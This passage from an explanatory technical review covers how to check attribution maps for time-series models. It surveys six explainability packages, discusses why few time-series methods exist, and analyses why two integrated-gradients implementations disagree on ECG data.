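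1. **Fix the set-up.** Choose the output to explain, the removal rule and the size of the pieces to remove before looking at any results. Record the software package too, since packages can disagree about the same method.
2. **Test the removal rule without a map.** Replace random stretches, then the whole series, and note what the model predicts. If small random replacements already change the output greatly, use a gentler rule. If the fully replaced series gets a confident label, expect misleading results for that class.
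3. **Run deletion and insertion.** Measure the model's output rather than its accuracy. Use at least two removal rules, including one that the attribution method does not use itself, and remove both single readings and longer stretches.
4. **Compare with simple rankings.** Include random order and an obvious rule of thumb, such as newest readings first for forecasts or largest readings first for ECGs.
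5. **Look for cancellation.** Record the output after every removal. Then remove the positive and negative readings separately and check that the output falls in one case and rises in the other.
6. **Separate the results.** Report them for each class and plot every series instead of giving only an average.
7. **Plant a pattern.** Train the same kind of model on similar data with a known pattern. Replace the pattern with fresh background and confirm that the model can no longer tell the classes apart. Only then check whether the attribution method finds it.
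8. **Test the map that matters.** Before using a map to make a decision about one patient or product, run the deletion test on that series, because a good average can include maps that do no better than chance.

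## Why few methods have been built for temporal data

Checking an attribution map requires software, and most of the methods in today's packages come from work on images and tables.

### How few there are

Peter and colleagues reviewed the available packages in 2026. On 5 December 2025 they ran five searches, such as "xai time-series", on GitHub. The searches returned 750 entries, or 589 without duplicates. They dropped repositories with almost no users, which left 115. They then checked these by hand and kept six, excluding any that did not claim to support time series, had fewer than two explanation methods and fewer than two evaluation metrics, could not be installed as a Python package, or lacked a publication or adequate instructions.

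| Package | Explanation methods | Made for time series | Evaluation metrics | Made for time series | Last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| time_interpret | 18 | 9 | 17 | 2 | September 2025 |
| TSInterpret | 16 | 6 | 0 | 0 | November 2025 |
| XTSC-Bench | 16 | 6 | 11 | 0 | October 2023 |
| SIGN-XAI-2 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | December 2025 |
| Quantus | 26 | 0 | 36 | 0 | July 2025 |
| tsCaptum | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | November 2024 |

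Many methods appear in several packages, and XTSC-Bench takes all of its methods from TSInterpret. Counting each method once, there are 51, of which 16 were explicitly made for time series. Only one, DFT-LRP, produces frequency maps, and it was designed for single-channel series.

Even 16 overstates the number of attribution methods. Four produce counterfactuals instead of attribution maps. Temporal Saliency Rescaling and the Time Forward Tunnel are procedures for adapting other methods, and RETAIN is a network with built-in attention weights, so it cannot explain an existing model. Of the remaining nine, six are versions of occlusion, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation or LIME, and the other three are FIT, Dynamask and ExtrMask.

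The packages also contain 52 metrics for grading explanations. Six work only on images, 44 are compatible with time series, and two (mask information and mask entropy, from the Dynamask paper) come from work on time series. Both of these add up a quantity over a set of readings, so neither depends on the order of the time steps. Shuffling the time steps of the map and the expected answer together would not change either result. Other metrics, including two from *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* (Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues, 2019), are not in any of the six packages.

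At least 15 attribution methods for time series, including TimeSHAP, WindowSHAP, TS-MULE, LIMESegment, WinIT, TimeREISE, TimeX++ and FreqRISE, had been published by the date of the search but are in none of the six packages. Some, such as TIMING, have their own public code, but the review excluded repositories with a single method and no metrics. Nobody appears to have counted the methods in papers, for time series or for other data. The shortage is therefore well documented for general-purpose packages, where about a third of the methods are made for time series, but less certain for research as a whole.

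The software is also improving. According to an earlier survey that Peter and colleagues cite, only one package explicitly supported time series in 2022. *TSInterpret* (2022), which introduced the package of the same name, described a unified framework for time series as "still missing".

Two tools appeared after the 2025 search. tslens, released in August 2026, offers more than a dozen methods and can explain each step of a forecast separately. *Time series saliency maps*, a 2026 conference paper, extends integrated gradients to complex numbers, such as those a Fourier transform produces, and comes with an open-source library. The review's count of one frequency method is therefore out of date for software in general.

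### Possible reasons for the shortage

No study appears to have measured why so few attribution methods have been built for time series. Several difficulties could plausibly explain it, but the evidence mostly shows that they exist, not that they kept people from developing methods.

Few methods have been built for temporal data partly because general methods already run on time series. A convolutional network slides its filters along two axes for images and one for time series, but the gradients work in the same way. Rojat and colleagues note that most methods that pass information backwards through an image network can also explain a time-series network. Their examples include class activation mapping, which combines the outputs of a network's last convolutional layer into a heat map. Researchers have applied it to more than 80 public time-series datasets, to recordings of surgeons' movements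 and to X-ray diffraction data.

General attribution methods can be applied to time series with little change to the code. Captum, a widely used package, illustrates its integrated gradients function with an image of 3 × 32 × 32 values, but the same function would accept an ECG of 12 × 5,000. If the user gives no replacement value, the function uses zero for both, even though zero does not naturally mean "absent" in many series. This ease of transfer is well documented, and it is reasonable to infer that it discouraged people from building methods specifically for temporal data.

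People also find it hard to check a raw signal by eye. Schlegel and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most explanation methods were designed for images and relied on visual inspection to show that they worked. Rojat and colleagues suggest that time series might have received less work because signals are hard to read, but this is a guess. The difficulty could also have led to more work, since people need more help with data they cannot read. It is a better explanation for slow testing than for the lack of new methods.

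Real data also rarely come with expected explanations. Peter and colleagues found that only three of the six packages provide datasets, and only two of those include any with expected explanations, all of them synthetic. The two large public archives of real and simulated series, with 128 and 30 datasets, have no expected explanations. Neither do the two clinical datasets in time_interpret, one of which is not openly accessible.

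The shortage of known answers is well documented, but image researchers face it too when they test faithfulness. An outline around a dog in a photograph shows where the dog is, but not which pixels the model used. The outline still lets researchers quickly check plausibility, so the shortage probably matters most in combination with the difficulty of inspecting signals by eye.

Another possible reason is that signals from different fields share few features. Photographs of very different things all contain edges, textures and objects, but the P wave in an ECG has no counterpart in a record of electricity demand. GRAIL's regions suit heartbeats because cardiologists have already named the parts, and someone adapting it to engine noise would have to define new ones. The tasks differ too, and Peter and colleagues say that forecasting and anomaly detection have received even less study than classification.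 These differences could explain why many methods appear in one paper and never reach a shared package, but no source tests this inference.

The last explanation is that many of the packages reuse code written for other data. All 26 methods in Quantus, the most popular of the six, come from three other packages, and none is specific to time series. tsCaptum reuses Captum's methods and groups time steps into chunks to save computation. Even *SIGNed XAI for Image and Time Series Models*, the introductory page for SIGN-XAI-2, demonstrates the package on a photograph.

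This reuse can bring in settings that suit images better than signals. Zennit, the package on which SIGN-XAI-2 is built, uses a default occlusion window of 8 on every axis except the one that separates examples. On a colour image, the window is a patch of 8 × 8 pixels across all three colours. On a twelve-lead ECG with 500 readings per second, the window covers eight leads for 16 milliseconds, which is much shorter than a QRS complex, and it cannot separate the effects of those leads. Users can change the setting if they notice the problem.

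Reuse of general methods is the best-documented reason that packages contain few time-series methods. It does not explain how many methods researchers invent, but it may affect which ones they use, because an already installed general method is easier to include in a comparison than a specialized method with its own code and requirements.

### Whether more special methods are needed

There may be few methods built for time series partly because general ones are often good enough. Jang and colleagues found that ordinary integrated gradients did "remarkably well" when tested against newer time-series methods. In the first tests by Schlegel and colleagues, SHAP worked reliably for every kind of model they tried, while DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient saliency worked better with particular architectures. A specialized method can also do worse than a general one outside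 the case it was built for, as FIT did when effects were delayed.

Many temporal properties also don't require a new method. A user can group readings into segments, crop a series to keep out later values, or put an inverse Fourier transform in front of the model to get scores for frequencies. Each of these adjustments works with several general methods. Counting only methods made for time series therefore understates what existing software can do, although the user has to know which adjustment to make.

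This argument has limits, since Jang and colleagues still saw reason to adapt integrated gradients to time series, and a general method's good result may depend on how the test removes parts of the input.

Some questions do need a different kind of output. An attribution map cannot show, for example, how channels depend on one another. Peter and colleagues say that gradient-based methods are fast but cannot reveal such dependencies, while methods that alter the input can reveal them but are slower, and they suggest combining the two. For example, gradients could narrow 60,000 ECG readings down to 20 short segments, and the user could then remove the segments in pairs, of which there are only 190. However, the gradients could miss a relevant segment at the first stage.

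### When two packages disagree

A general method can also give different results in different packages. Peter and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 3,316 twelve-lead recordings to distinguish right bundle branch block from healthy ECGs. They explained its predictions with five methods, each from more than one package. Gradient saliency, occlusion, feature ablation and deconvolution (another gradient-based method) gave identical maps when the settings matched.

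Two implementations of integrated gradients produced different maps for the same ECGs, even though both used zeros as replacement values and 50 steps along the path. One implementation came from TSInterpret, which runs Captum's code, and the other from SIGN-XAI-2, which runs Zennit's. Across 443 ECGs, the rank correlation between the two maps averaged −0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.11, and was never above 0.5.

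The maps still overlapped in their top readings, even though their overall rankings were slightly opposed. Peter and colleagues took the top 5% of readings from each map and divided the number that appeared in both sets by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.26, which means the maps shared roughly 40% of their top readings. Two random selections would be expected to score 0.026.

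The review describes the 443 ECGs as the whole test set, but it also gives the test set as a tenth of 3,316 recordings, or about 332, and does not explain the discrepancy. The reported accuracy of 96.98% matches 321 correct out of 331 but no whole number out of 443, so the accuracy and the map comparison probably come from different sets of recordings. This does not explain why the maps disagree, since both packages were run on the same ECGs.

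Peter and colleagues do not identify the cause. If the general set-up was the same throughout, the agreement on the other four methods makes some explanations unlikely. For example, the saliency maps should also have differed if the packages had explained different classes, or if one had explained the raw class score and the other the probability. SignXAI's *PyTorch Implementation*, an older guide to the SIGN-XAI software, recommends raw scores, so this setting can easily differ between tools.

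Another candidate is normalisation. The TSInterpret documentation page *TSR*, from FZI Forschungszentrum Informatik, lists it as a default for saliency methods but does not give the formula. Rescaling a whole map to run from 0 to 1 keeps its scores in the same order, so it cannot change a rank correlation. Taking absolute values or rescaling each lead separately could change the correlation, but would probably have affected the other gradient-based methods as well.

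The cause is therefore more likely to be specific to integrated gradients. A small model shows what could go wrong. Suppose

$$f = 3A + B^2$$

with $A = -0.1$, $B = 1$ and a replacement value of zero for both. The output is 0.7, and it is 0 when both readings are replaced. Three calculations that are easy to confuse give different scores:

| Calculation | Score of $A$ | Score of $B$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
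| Integrated gradients | −0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Average slope along the path, not multiplied by the reading | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Slope at the real input, multiplied by the reading | −0.3 | 2 | 1.7 |

Only the first has the correct sum. The second leaves out the multiplication by $x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d}$, which moves $A$ from last place to first. Captum multiplies by default but has an option to turn this off. Zennit's documentation calls its result "the path integral of the gradients", which could describe either version, because a mathematical path integral already includes the distance travelled.

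A missing multiplication would fit the published numbers. It would reverse the score's sign for readings below zero and leave it unchanged for readings above zero. If slightly more readings are below zero, as can happen when a few tall peaks raise a lead's average, the overall rank correlation could be slightly negative. The top readings could still overlap, because a tall positive peak with a steep positive slope scores highly with or without the multiplication. This is only a possible cause, and confirming it would require checking the code.

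A second possibility is that SIGN-XAI-2 changed the gradients. Zennit lets users supply rules that alter the backward pass, as in layer-wise relevance propagation, and integrated gradients then adds up the altered gradients. If SIGN-XAI-2 supplied such rules for integrated gradients but not for saliency, only integrated gradients would differ.

Numerical error is a less likely cause. In the small model, adding up the slopes at 50 evenly spaced points that end at the real input gives $B$ a score of 1.02 instead of 1. Errors can be larger in a deep network, but only very large ones would turn a strong positive correlation into a negative one.

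It is also unclear which map is more faithful. Peter and colleagues give an example where only the Zennit-based map highlights the M-shaped pattern that cardiologists expect in lead V1. That makes the map more plausible, but the network may have used something else. If the missing multiplication is the cause, the more plausible map would be the one that departs from the published formula. The review shares two authors with the paper behind SIGN-XAI-2, which is another reason to want a test that does not depend on how the map looks.

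### What this means for choosing a tool

The review found one disagreement among five methods, which is too few to estimate how common such disagreements are. But the disagreement shows that "integrated gradients with zeros and 50 steps" does not fully describe how someone produced a map. Two studies reporting results for the same method may have tested different calculations, so a useful record also names the package, its version and every setting.

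A user can catch some errors by running a package on a model simple enough to solve by hand. The model above would quickly expose a missing multiplication. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) uses a similar approach on a larger scale, comparing a new package with Captum, Zennit and two others on simulated models and data. For a real network, the scores from integrated gradients should add up to the change in output, and Captum can report how far off the sum is. A large gap shows that something is wrong, but the map can still be wrong even if the sum is correct.

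Default settings need checking too. Zennit uses 20 steps for integrated gradients by default, while Captum uses 50. Occlusion usually hides what is inside the window, but Zennit's default hides everything outside it. In the earlier example of two abnormal beats, ordinary occlusion scores both zero, but Zennit's default would give each a high score if the window were wide enough to cover it, because either beat alone preserves the prediction. Both results are correct, since ordinary occlusion measures whether a beat is necessary for the prediction and Zennit's default measures whether it is sufficient.

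Comparing packages is harder for methods made for time series. None of the 16 in the review has two independent implementations among the six packages, because XTSC-Bench reuses TSInterpret's code. A comparison like the one that exposed the problem with integrated gradients would therefore not reveal a mistake in, for example, time_interpret's version of FIT. Users can instead check results against the original researchers' code, where available, or against a small example with a known answer.

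The tslens package includes WinTSR and comes from the same developer, but it may not reproduce WinTSR's published results by default. Users have to turn on the "legacy_normalize" setting to get the normalisation used for those results. Anyone who compares a new method with WinTSR therefore has to state which version they used.
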